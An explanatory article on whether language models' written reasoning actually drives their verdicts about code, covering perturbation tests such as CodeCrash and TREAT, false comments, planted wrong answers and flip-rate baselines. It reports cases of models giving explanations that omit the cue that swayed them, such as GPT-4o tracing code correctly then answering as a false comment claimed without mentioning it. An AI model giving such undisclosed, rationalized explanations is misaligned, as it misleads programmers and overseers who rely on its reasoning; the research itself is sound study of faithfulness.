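# Does a Language Model's Reasoning About Code Drive Its Verdict? Evidence from Perturbation Tests

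## What it means for reasoning to drive a verdict about code

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, including source code. Programmers give these models finished programs and ask what a function returns, whether it meets its specification, or whether an attacker could exploit it. The model's final answer is its verdict. It usually also writes an explanation, which is text in support of the verdict that may come before or after it. A chain of thought is an explanation in which the model reasons step by step before giving its verdict. Reasoning models are trained to write long chains of thought.

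Readers tend to assume that a model's explanation describes how it reached its verdict. A programmer who reads that a loop stops one element short will check the loop. If the model actually rejected the program because of a misleading comment further up, the programmer is checking the wrong line. Perturbation tests examine the link between verdict and explanation. A researcher changes something in the program that should not matter, such as a comment, a variable name or code that never runs, or changes the written reasoning itself. The researcher then compares the model's new verdict and explanation with the originals.

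### The judgements and how to check them

Output prediction gives the verdicts that are easiest to check. The model receives a program and an input and states what the program returns, and anyone can run the code to see whether it is right. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) provides 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output, which several later experiments reuse. A language model wrote about 102,000 candidate functions around standard operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. The researchers then filtered out anything random, slow or heavy on arithmetic, so that a good programmer could trace each remaining function in about a minute. One function removes any trailing letters "a" from a string and then any trailing letters "e". On "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the string ends in "e", so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4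 answered "xxxx". It was the strongest model in the 2024 comparison, and it got 63% of outputs right when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote a chain of thought first.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so that evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than a model's training data. One of the benchmark's four parts copies the output-prediction format of CRUXEval but uses programs that people wrote for contest problems. These programs are more complex than CRUXEval's and have meaningful function names, whereas every CRUXEval function is named f. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a perturbation benchmark, draws on both sets, with 479 LiveCodeBench problems from 85 contest solutions. Short runnable programs suit perturbation tests because the researcher can run an edited program again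 and confirm that its output hasn't changed.

In vulnerability detection, the verdict is whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Running the code once can't settle that, so researchers rely on labels from public vulnerability records or from test suites with planted flaws. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) points out that deployed scanners receive author names, commit messages and the results of other tools along with the code, and any of these might sway the model's verdict.

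In correctness judging, a model decides whether an implementation meets a specification written in ordinary language, without running any tests. Asking for an explanation can itself change the verdict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct programs, and that they can do so much more often when the prompt also asks for an explanation and a fix. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) audited the benchmarks and then repeated an experiment of this kind by Jin and Chen. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate by 5.4 percentage points, but by only 2.2 points (from 3.7% to 5.9%) after adjudicators corrected the labels. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but because the effect exists, a perturbation test should keep the prompt constant and change only the program or the reasoning.

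Two other, less common tasks are bug location, in which the model names the faulty line or function, and equivalence checking, in which it decides whether two programs behave alike on every input. No finite number of test runs can establish equivalence in general, but researchers can create an equivalent pair by applying a semantics-preserving edit to a program, which changes its text but not its behaviour.

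### Plausible, correct and faithful explanations

Consider this function:

```python
def f(xs):
    return all(a <= b for a, b in zip(xs, xs[1:]))
```

It pairs each element of a list with the next one and returns True if no element is larger than the one after it. For the input [1, 1, 2], the pairs are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Both comparisons hold, so the output is True.

Suppose a model answers True and explains that each element is at most as large as the next. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, and correct, meaning that it is true of the program. But the reader cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the verdict. The model may have made the two comparisons, or it may have answered True because lists in such exercises are usually in order and then written an explanation that fits. An explanation can also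 be faithful but incorrect. If a model misreads `<=` as `<`, answers False and explains that 1 is not less than 1, both its verdict and its explanation are wrong, but the explanation is faithful if the misreading produced the verdict.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness and drew two methodological rules from the distinction. The first is that human ratings should not be used to judge faithfulness. They measure plausibility, since a person who could see how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. The second is that labels of the right answer should not be used either, because explanations of wrong verdicts should be as faithful as explanations of right ones. These rules exclude a good deal of evidence that looks relevant. In Farrag's study, model judges found that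 99.5% of explanations identified the planted defect, which is strong evidence that the explanations were correct but does not show whether they were faithful. A correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation either, as *Beyond True or False* (2026) reports that flawed reasoning frequently accompanies correct verdicts on vulnerabilities.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation in words leaves out some of what the model did, so a critic can always find a mismatch. They preferred to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model, task and kind of input.

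*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the idea into four criteria. The steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend causally on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, though not every internal computation. It should also be sound by ordinary standards of logic. This last criterion fits poorly with the others, since, as the paper acknowledges, a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. For code, it seems better to treat soundness as part of correctness, since the model that misread `<=` fails only on soundness.

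### Two routes from program to verdict

Ideally, the program shapes the model's reasoning, and the reasoning determines the verdict. But the model conditions on both the program and the reasoning when it produces the verdict, so the program can also affect the verdict directly. A stray cue that comes with the program, such as a comment or an author's name, can therefore change the verdict either by changing the reasoning or by acting on the verdict independently of the reasoning.

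A post-hoc explanation is fitted to a verdict that something else had already determined. A chain of thought can be post-hoc even when it appears before the verdict, because the model may already be likely to give a certain answer before it writes anything. Rationalization is a related case where the model builds an argument for a suggested answer instead of working the answer out from the code.

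Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately. In terms of the present example, let *x* be the clean program and *x′* the same program with a misleading comment. Let *c* be the reasoning the model writes for *x*, and *c′* the reasoning it writes for *x′*. Write *p*(*x*, *c*) for the probability that the model gives the answer the comment suggests when it has program *x* and reasoning *c* in front of it. Averaged over many programs,

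- direct effect = *p*(*x′*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c′*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of a wrong answer from adding the comment while keeping the original reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from leaving the comment out but using the reasoning the model wrote when the comment was present. Suppose the probability of the wrong answer is 0.05 with the clean program and the original reasoning, 0.15 with the comment and the original reasoning, and 0.65 with the clean program and the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.60, so most of the comment's influence passes through the written reasoning.

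Zaman and Srivastava gave models general-knowledge and science questions with a hint, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, and examined chains of thought that never mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect on three small open models was above zero on every task. When the hint gave the answer away in a metadata field, the direct effect was generally larger. So the same model can use its reasoning or bypass it, depending on the cue.

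### Editing the input and editing the reasoning

Perturbation tests fall into two families, and both took shape in 2023 on questions that had nothing to do with code.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues edited the input, arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought contained detailed justifications for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern. Editing the input this way shows what the verdict depends on, but it gives evidence about the explanation only if the researcher also checks whether the explanation mentions the cue.

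In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer. If that answer matched the full chain's answer, the remaining sentences had made no difference. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there, and asked for its answer. One problem said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain of thought, the model used the wrong figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

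The results varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of easier science questions. The size of the accuracy gain did not predict how much the answers depended on the chain of thought. On a set of logic questions, the gain was about one point, yet the answers depended on the written steps more than in any other task except algebra. GPT-4's 18-point gain on CRUXEval therefore does not by itself show how much its verdict on any given function depended on the steps it wrote.

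Editing the reasoning tests whether the verdict depends on it. If the verdict follows a planted mistake, the text evidently influenced it. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text, or it may have worked out the right value from the program and corrected the error without saying so. Short programs make such corrections easy. Agreement between an unedited chain of thought and its verdict is even weaker evidence, as Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking the Chain* before they edit execution traces (line-by-line records of variable values) for CRUXEval functions. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged the more basic limit that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check their tests against.

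The two families of tests can disagree about the same models. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, and concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most tasks. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, edited inputs for 75 models and found the larger and more capable ones more faithful on every metric. The results conflict mostly because the tests define faithfulness differently. Siegel and colleagues separate causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes what mattered to the answer. A strong model may be able to trace a three-line function without writing anything down, and still describe accurately how the function works.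 Reasoning written before the verdict can be faithful in either sense, but an explanation added afterwards can be faithful only in the second.

### One function and one false comment

We now add a false comment, "strictly increasing", above the function's return line. The code still uses `<=`, so it still returns True for [1, 1, 2]. A strict check would return False, because 1 is not less than 1. The model answered True for the clean version and explained that both comparisons hold. With the comment in place, four things can happen.

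| Verdict | Explanation | In the example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still True | Unchanged | Both comparisons hold | The comment did not visibly affect this answer | Whether the comparisons produced the verdict |
| Still True | Changed | The list is "strictly increasing", or the comment is wrong | The wording moved and the verdict did not | Whether the verdict depends on the explanation at all |
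| Now False | Unchanged | Both comparisons hold, yet the answer is False | The verdict is fragile and does not follow from the explanation | Whether the comment or chance caused the change |
| Now False | Changed | 1 is not less than 1 | The verdict is fragile | Whether the explanation reports the comment's part in it |

The second row covers two very different kinds of explanation. In one, the model falsely calls [1, 1, 2] strictly increasing, so its correct verdict must have had some other basis. In the other, the model notes the comment and rejects it, as a careful reviewer would. A researcher who records only that the words changed will not distinguish between them.

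Most of the debate in the literature is about the last row. If the model writes that the comment describes a strict check and that the answer is therefore False, it has made a mistake but disclosed the reason. A flipped verdict alone shows fragility. Calling the explanation unfaithful also requires evidence that it leaves out the cue. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in its counterfactual test, under which at least one of the words inserted into the input should appear in the explanation if the insertion changes the prediction. A model that writes only "1 is not less than 1, so the result is False" fails this test because it doesn't mention the comment.

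Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation that leaves something out may only be incomplete. The comment may have caused the model to misread `<=`, and the misreading may then have produced the verdict. In that case the explanation omits the comment's influence but correctly reports that the misreading led to the verdict. In their experiments, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that single answers often omit a cue the model could have reported. Extra attempts helped little with hints in metadata or visual marks, however, so the objection does not cover every cue. Their automatic detector of mentions was also poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall. The objection is still logically sound, and the indirect effect offers a way to test it, by pasting the explanation under the clean program and checking whether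 the verdict is still False.

How often a model's reasoning mentions a cue varies widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. Among cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

### Flip rates and the rerun baseline

A result on one function proves little, so studies report totals across many programs. The flip rate is the share of programs whose verdict changes after an edit. Suppose a researcher adds a misleading comment to each of 200 programs. The verdict goes from right to wrong on 28 programs, goes from wrong to right on 8, and stays the same on the rest. Accuracy falls by (28 − 8) / 200, or 10 percentage points, while the flip rate is (28 + 8) / 200, or 18%. The fall in accuracy understates how many verdicts changed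 because the 8 corrections offset 8 of the new errors.

In practice the cancellation can be complete. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words in front of exam questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on one multiple-choice exam did not change, but it fell by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. A flip rate detects these changes, but it counts correcting a wrong answer the same as abandoning a right one, as Huang and Zhang (2026) describe in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* for models whose users dispute an answer. The 28 and the 8 are therefore worth reporting separately.

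Some verdicts would have flipped without the comment, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and the same prompt can yield different verdicts on different runs. If 6% of the 200 verdicts change when the researcher reruns the unedited programs, the comment can account for only the remaining 18 − 6 = 12 percentage points. Huang and Zhang include this subtraction in their measure by replaying each conversation with the user's challenge deleted. Zhang and colleagues estimate a noise floor from repeated runs without the added text and subtract it.

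For code, the baseline can be large. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of one software library, in which 6.3% of 8,115 candidate bugs switched between "buggy" and "false positive" at least once. Any two of those scans would differ on fewer candidates. Verdicts were much less stable in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which ran each of 26 prompts ten times. On average, 81% of a prompt's runs gave its most common verdict about vulnerability. If those verdicts take only two values, two runs of the same prompt disagree roughly a fifth to a third of the time, so a flip rate of 18% after an edit would not be evidence that the edit had an effect. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs.

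A rerun controls for chance but not for the presence of extra text. Since pseudo-words can flip answers, a misleading comment might flip them just by adding text. A better comparison is with the same programs carrying a harmless comment of similar length. Only the additional flips under the misleading comment should be attributed to its false content.

The baseline also matters for judging explanations. Of the 36 flips in the example, about 12 would be expected from a plain rerun, and when chance alone changed the verdict, an explanation that doesn't mention the comment has left out nothing that mattered. Counting every unmentioned flip as unfaithful would therefore overstate the problem. Counting mentions alone can also mislead, because a model that repeats the whole program, comments included, in every explanation would pass the counterfactual test each time. *The Probabilities Also Matter*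 (2024) therefore requires explanations to mention what had an effect and leave out what did not. Siegel and colleagues measure this as the correlation between whether the verdict flipped and whether the explanation mentions the edit. If the explanations mention the comment in 27 of the 36 flipped cases and in 41 of the 164 others, the correlation is about 0.41. If a model's mentions are unrelated to its flips, the expected correlation is zero, however often it mentions the comment.

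## False comments and printed messages in output prediction

Lam and colleagues built CodeCrash to test how false comments and other edits affect output prediction. They took 1,279 questions from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench, edited each program without changing its return value, and compared the accuracy of 17 models before and after. The published paper (NeurIPS 2025) gives averages over all the edits, so the figures below for single edits come from a May 2025 preprint.

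Before editing the programs, the researchers parsed each one into a syntax tree and converted it back to code. This removed the original comments and standardized the formatting, so no false comment appeared beside a true one. After each edit, they ran the program on the given input to confirm that it still returned the expected value. The models were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama and Qwen2.5, all from 2024. Each model answered every question three times under instructions to output only the answer, and once with a chain of thought.

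The repeated direct answers provide a rerun baseline. In 95.8% of cases, including those with edited programs, the three answers were all right or all wrong. The rest split two to one, so two of the three possible pairs disagreed. Overall, a pair of runs differed in correctness only about 2.8% of the time, so chance can't explain a 13-point fall in accuracy. However, Lam and colleagues report only accuracy, so the flip rates could be higher than the drops in accuracy.

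### Edits that leave the return value alone

The sortedness check from the previous section can illustrate the edits if it is written as a loop with a meaningful name:

```python
def is_sorted(xs):
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i - 1] > xs[i]:
            return False
    return True
```

On [1, 1, 2] it still returns True. The renaming edit replaces every name with a placeholder, so `is_sorted(xs)` becomes `f(Var_1)`. Another edit rewrites conditions in a roundabout form. For example, `if xs[i - 1] > xs[i]:` becomes `if (lambda: xs[i - 1] > xs[i])():`, which wraps the comparison in a small function and calls it at once. The garbage-code edit adds loops that never start, functions that nothing calls, and global variables that share a name with a local one. The combined structural edit applies all three:

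```python
Var_1 = 59

def f(Var_1):
    while False:
        Var_3 = Var_1
    def f1():
        f2()
    def f2():
        f1()
    for Var_2 in range(1, len(Var_1)):
        if (lambda: Var_1[Var_2 - 1] > Var_1[Var_2])():
            return False
    return True
```

The 59 has no effect because, inside the function, `Var_1` refers to the list. The functions `f1` and `f2` would call each other forever, but the program never calls either of them.

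The remaining two edits add false text. GPT-4o wrote candidate messages, and the researchers kept generic ones that plainly contradict what code does. They attached the messages to eight kinds of syntax element, including function definitions, loops, conditions, assignments, return statements and operations on lists. In one edit the messages are comments:

```python
def is_sorted(xs):
    # The loop's purpose is for clarity, not computation.
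    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i - 1] > xs[i]:
            return False
    return True  # This function maps any input directly to zero as part of its design.
```

In the other, the program prints messages from the same pool:

```python
    print("The loop's purpose is for clarity, not computation.")
```

The printed version shows extra text on the screen, but the function returns the same value.

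Comparing comments with print statements tests why a model would believe a false message. Programmers write comments to describe the nearby code, while a printed string is data the program outputs, not documentation. If models believed comments because comments are meant to describe code, the same sentence should lose most of its influence inside a print statement. The difference also matters in practice, because a tool can strip all comments before the model sees the program but can't remove print statements as easily.

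CodeCrash also has an edit that plants a specific wrong return value, which the next section covers.

### How much accuracy each edit cost

The preprint gives these average drops for the 17 models, in percentage points:

| Edit | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | Both, direct | Both, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 | – |
| Rewritten conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | – |
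| Garbage code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 | – |
| All three combined | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 | 10.7 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| False printed messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 14.6 |

Renaming had little effect on CRUXEval, where every function is already called f, and a much larger one on LiveCodeBench, where a name such as `minimumCost` reveals the function's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost more than 16 points on LiveCodeBench. So when these models answered directly, they were partly predicting what a function's name suggested it should return. Unlike the false messages, renaming removes true information. A drop after renaming therefore shows that a model had been using the names, but not that it would follow a name that contradicts the code.

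Garbage code had the opposite pattern, with twice the effect on CRUXEval as on LiveCodeBench. Lam and colleagues attribute this to LiveCodeBench's meaningful names, which remain after the edit and help the model ignore the added code. The combined edit removes those names, and it lowered accuracy on both sets by slightly more than the sum of the drops from its three component edits.

False comments and false printed messages hurt direct answers by almost the same amount. For 16 of the 17 models, the problem set on which false comments hurt more was also the one on which false prints hurt more. When answering directly, the models seem to have been influenced by statements about the program wherever these appeared, which counts against the idea that they gave comments special authority.

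The published paper's main figures are relative drops, meaning the share of its original accuracy that a model lost. Lam and colleagues report average drops of 23.2% for direct answers and 13.8% with a chain of thought. These averages don't measure the effect of false text alone. The preprint's averages are almost identical, at 23.2% and 13.7%, and it explicitly gives half the weight to the combined structural edit, a quarter to the planted wrong answers, and an eighth each to comments and prints.

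Relative drops also overstate how much the chain of thought protected accuracy. Writing out steps raised average accuracy on the clean programs from about 57% to 78%, so a drop of the same number of points became a smaller relative loss. Printed messages lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for direct answers and 14.6 points with a chain of thought, yet the relative drop shrank from 23.6% to 19.6%. For false comments, the chain of thought reduced both the relative drop, from 24.1% to 14.9%, and the absolute drop, from 13.5 to 11.0 points.

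The effect of a chain of thought varied widely between models. It cut GPT-4o's loss to false comments from 13.3 points to 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 23.7 to 5.6, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 17.5 to 15.9. Qwen2.5-14B got worse, with its loss rising from 18.1 points to 24.9 for false comments and from 16.0 to 30.7 for printed messages. Even relative to starting accuracy, which was higher with a chain of thought, six of the 17 models lost more to printed messages when they wrote out their steps, although for four of them the difference was under two percentage points.

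The direct answers came without explanations, so those results show only what the verdicts depended on. Only the runs with a chain of thought can show whether the influence of a false message appears in the explanation, and for these runs Lam and colleagues give selected cases rather than counts.

### Where the false message enters the reasoning

In one of their cases, a model treats a printed message as fact. The program counts how often each character occurs in a string and returns the list of counts. For the input "URW rNB", each of the seven characters, including the space, occurs once, so the function returns a list of seven 1s. The edited version prints several false messages, ending just before the return statement with one to the effect that the function ignores its variables and outputs an empty list.

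Qwen2.5-72B worked through this program with a chain of thought. It listed the printed messages in order, including the last one, and correctly described how the loop updates the counts. It then wrote that the return statement would normally return the counts, but concluded that the result was an empty list because the statement was "independent of any variables". It went back over the input character by character and wrote down the correct dictionary, with seven entries of 1, then repeated its claim about the return statement and gave the empty list as its verdict.

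Both the verdict and the explanation changed, which is one of the four outcomes described in the previous section. The explanation is wrong, but a reader can find the faulty step, because the message appears among the printed lines and the model uses it in the very next step. The message affected the verdict through the written reasoning. The correct dictionary also rules out the simplest account of the error, that the model couldn't follow the code.

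This case helps explain why false printed messages did more harm than false comments once models wrote out their steps. Print statements execute, so a faithful trace has to include them, which puts the false message in the chain of thought alongside true statements about the program. A step-by-step trace can leave out comments because they never execute. Lam and colleagues offer a similar explanation.

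A comment that the chain of thought never mentions can still affect the verdict. In another case from Lam and colleagues, GPT-4o traced a short function that gathers the elements of three tuples as dictionary keys. A false comment on the line that adds the keys described that line as having no effect. They report that GPT-4o worked out the correct result step by step, then answered as if the comment were true, without mentioning it. This chain of thought fails the counterfactual test described earlier, and it is hard to defend as merely incomplete, because its steps lead to a different answer from the one GPT-4o gave. An automatic check that the last step matches the verdict would catch this error but miss Qwen's, where the two agree.

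Garbage code produced another kind of error. DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified a false condition, an empty loop and an uncalled function as dead code. Its explanation then mistakenly placed the next live line inside the empty loop and concluded that the line never ran, and the model answered 0 instead of 2. No text in the program had suggested 0. The model had lost track of the program's structure.

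In the published abstract, Lam and colleagues attribute the losses that remain with a chain of thought to "distractibility" and "rationalization". The printed-message case fits "distractibility" better, because Qwen2.5-72B worked out the answer from the code and gave no argument for the empty list beyond repeating the message. Nobody has sorted the full set of chains of thought, so it is unknown how often each kind of failure occurs.

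### Reasoning models and the later TREAT evaluation

The preprint also tested the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and o3-mini, the last at both low and high effort. All answered at least 93% of the clean CRUXEval questions and 98% of the clean LiveCodeBench questions correctly. The combined structural edit lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points, and printed messages lowered it by at most 3.6 points, usually less than 2. Comments still lowered it by 3 to 4 points on CRUXEval and by 2.7 to 12.3 points on LiveCodeBench. The largest drop was for o3-mini at low effort, which had answered 99% of the clean LiveCodeBench questions correctly. At high effort, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points.

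False comments and printed messages no longer have nearly equal effects in models trained to reason at length. These models discount a printed string as irrelevant to the return value but still give a comment some weight. In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues call this a residual bias toward treating comments as authoritative.

False comments also made reasoning models produce longer reasoning, even on questions they still got right, so a model's reasoning can change considerably without changing its verdict. DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning length on CRUXEval rose from 922 tokens (word fragments) to 1,424. In a separate test, the researchers raised the probability of a false comment at each eligible position from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. As the comments became denser, QwQ-32B's reasoning grew from 1,391 tokens to 1,814, while that of Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, shrank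 slightly from 295 to 275. Lam and colleagues infer that QwQ-32B was working through the contradictions, while Qwen2.5-72B sometimes reached a conclusion before fully analysing the code.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, reused the edits in October 2025 on later models and different problems. The two papers share authors, so this is an extension by the same group and not an independent replication. The new programs came from the practice sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank, with the main function's name masked, and the reported accuracies imply a set of about 200 questions. At that size, a change of half a percent is a single question. The relative changes for the seven reasoning models were:

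| Model | Clean accuracy | Combined structural edit | False comments | False prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | −1.5% | −2.5% | −1.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6% | −4.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% |

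These edits had essentially no effect on GPT-5, the newest model in the comparison. That result covers only short programs with generic messages, and GPT-5.2 does lose accuracy on some rewritten code (see the section on dead code and equivalent rewrites). Capability alone doesn't explain the differences in the table. Qwen3-235B lost over a quarter of its correct answers to false comments, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost about 5%.

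Nine other models answered directly and lost an average of 23% to false comments and 27% to printed messages, compared with 7% and 4% for the reasoning models. The nine models differed both in lacking reasoning training and in having no chance to write out any steps, so this comparison can't show how much of the advantage comes from the training. The average loss to false comments across all 16 models was 16.0%, calculated from the individual results, although the paper's text gives 20.0% in one place.

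### Sensible trust or failure to trace

Such losses can occur even in a model that follows code, because most comments in real programs are true and a reader who is unsure of the code should use them. How much weight to give a comment depends on how reliably the reader traces the code. Suppose that 90% of comments are true and that a model traces programs correctly 57% of the time, which is the average accuracy of direct answers on the clean programs. Suppose also that the two sources err independently and never make the same mistake. When they disagree, the comment is right about 79% of the time and the model's own trace about 12%, so the model should trust the comment. If the model traces correctly 99% of the time, its trace is right in about 91% of disagreements, and it should trust the trace instead.

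Much of the accuracy lost in direct answers could then come from a sensible habit of relying on comments. This habit works on ordinary programs, but it produces errors in CodeCrash, which removes the usual link between comments and code without telling the model. The accuracy drop shows that the verdict depends on something other than the code, but it doesn't show that the model can't trace the code.

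Three models that trace code well still gave false comments far more weight than their tracing ability justified. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell by only 2.5% after an edit that renamed everything, obscured the conditions and added dead code, so it could clearly follow messy programs of this kind. Yet it fell by 27.6% after false comments were added. o4-mini showed the same pattern, as did o3-mini at low effort on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points with the structural edit and 12.3 with the comments. The comparison also partly answers the worry that any added text might flip verdicts, because the structural edit adds plenty of irrelevant material too.

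The planted messages were also untrustworthy. One describes a variable as "never referenced again" even if the next line uses it. In the density test, Lam and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling as comments became more frequent. For a careful reader, the effect should level off, because noticing one false comment makes the others less believable. This evidence is only suggestive, since denser comments also make programs longer and increase the chance that one of the comments misdescribes the return value.

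If a model follows comments because it judges them reliable, telling it to ignore them should remove their influence. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and other non-code elements in LiveCodeBench programs. Accuracy hardly changed when the models answered directly. GPT-4o, for example, scored 45.7% with false comments and 45.9% with the instruction added, compared with 64.5% on clean programs. With a chain of thought, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, recovering about half of the accuracy it had lost to the false comments. GPT-4o recovered about a quarter of its loss and Qwen2.5-72B about an eighth. The instruction therefore removed some of the comments' influence once the models could write out steps. The influence that remained is hard to call sensible trust, because the user had told the models not to rely on the comments.

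CodeCrash has no condition with true or neutral comments of the same length, which would be the most useful control. If the model sensibly trusts comments, true ones should raise accuracy, false ones should lower it and neutral ones should have no effect, whereas if clutter is the cause, all three should lower it. The reverse task, in which the model receives an output and must find an input that produces it, provides indirect evidence against clutter, because false comments raised the accuracy of direct answers by 2.2 points on average. Many inputs can be correct in that task, and in one case GPT-4o used the comments as a reason to choose an input that avoided most of the program's branches, which happened to work. The content of the messages evidently influenced the model's answers, whether it helped or hurt accuracy.

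Averages also hide which wrong answers a model gave, and these can help explain its errors. In the character-counting program, an empty list matches the false message, while a list of six 1s would suggest a miscount. Sorting errors this way would separate models that followed the message from models that miscounted. Asking about intermediate values would also help. If a model correctly states every variable's value just before the return line but still gives the answer the comment suggests, it traced the code and then overrode the result. *CoRE*, by Gao, Peng and colleagues, presents a benchmark that checks these intermediate states and whether a model's predictions agree across different implementations of the same function. Adding false comments to such a test would show at which line a model stops following the code.

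## Planted wrong answers and the reasoning that defends them

A false comment that names a particular value makes it easier to tell why a model answered wrongly. If a comment says that a function returns 3 when it returns 4, a model that miscounts could answer almost anything, but a model that follows the comment will answer 3. CodeCrash includes an edit of this kind, which plants a wrong answer as a hint. The edit tests whether the model still traces the program to its own result or adopts the comment's value and argues for it in any explanation it writes.

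### How CodeCrash planted its answers

Lam and colleagues gave GPT-4o each program with a correct statement of its output and asked for an incorrect one. GPT-4o could change only the output value, not the function call or its input. The instructions asked for moderate changes, such as adding or removing elements of a list, and required the false value to remain plausible given the code. After checking that the value was wrong, the researchers put it in a comment on the function's definition or its return statement. One program returns 2 for the string "0011", and the edited version ends with this line:

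```python
    return ans  # The return value is 3
```

The generic false comments in the previous section misdescribe individual lines, so they can corrupt a trace at any point. A planted wrong answer misstates only the final result, so a model that traces the program correctly will not encounter the contradiction until it has its own result to compare.

### What the hints cost

The losses below are in percentage points, for a selection of the 17 models and for the average of all of them:

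| Model | CRUXEval, direct | LiveCodeBench, direct | CRUXEval, chain of thought | LiveCodeBench, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.8 | 31.0 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.3 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.6 | 22.3 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.3 | 20.1 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 gained |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.4 | 12.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
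| Average of 17 | 7.1 | 17.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The models that resisted generic false comments were not the ones that resisted planted answers. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.1 points to false comments when it answered directly but 32.1 to planted answers, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 points to false comments and 12.9 to planted answers. A single score for a model's susceptibility to misleading comments would hide this difference.

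Lam and colleagues attribute the larger losses on LiveCodeBench to its complexity, arguing that models rely on a hint when a program is too complex for them to reason about. Accuracy on the clean programs only partly supports this. The 17 models averaged 59% on CRUXEval and only slightly less, 54%, on LiveCodeBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, yet its loss there was three times as large. The type of output may also matter, though nobody has tested this. All three LiveCodeBench programs that Lam and colleagues reproduce return a single integer, and a wrong integer can look as plausible as the right one, whereas a wrong string may visibly conflict with the input.

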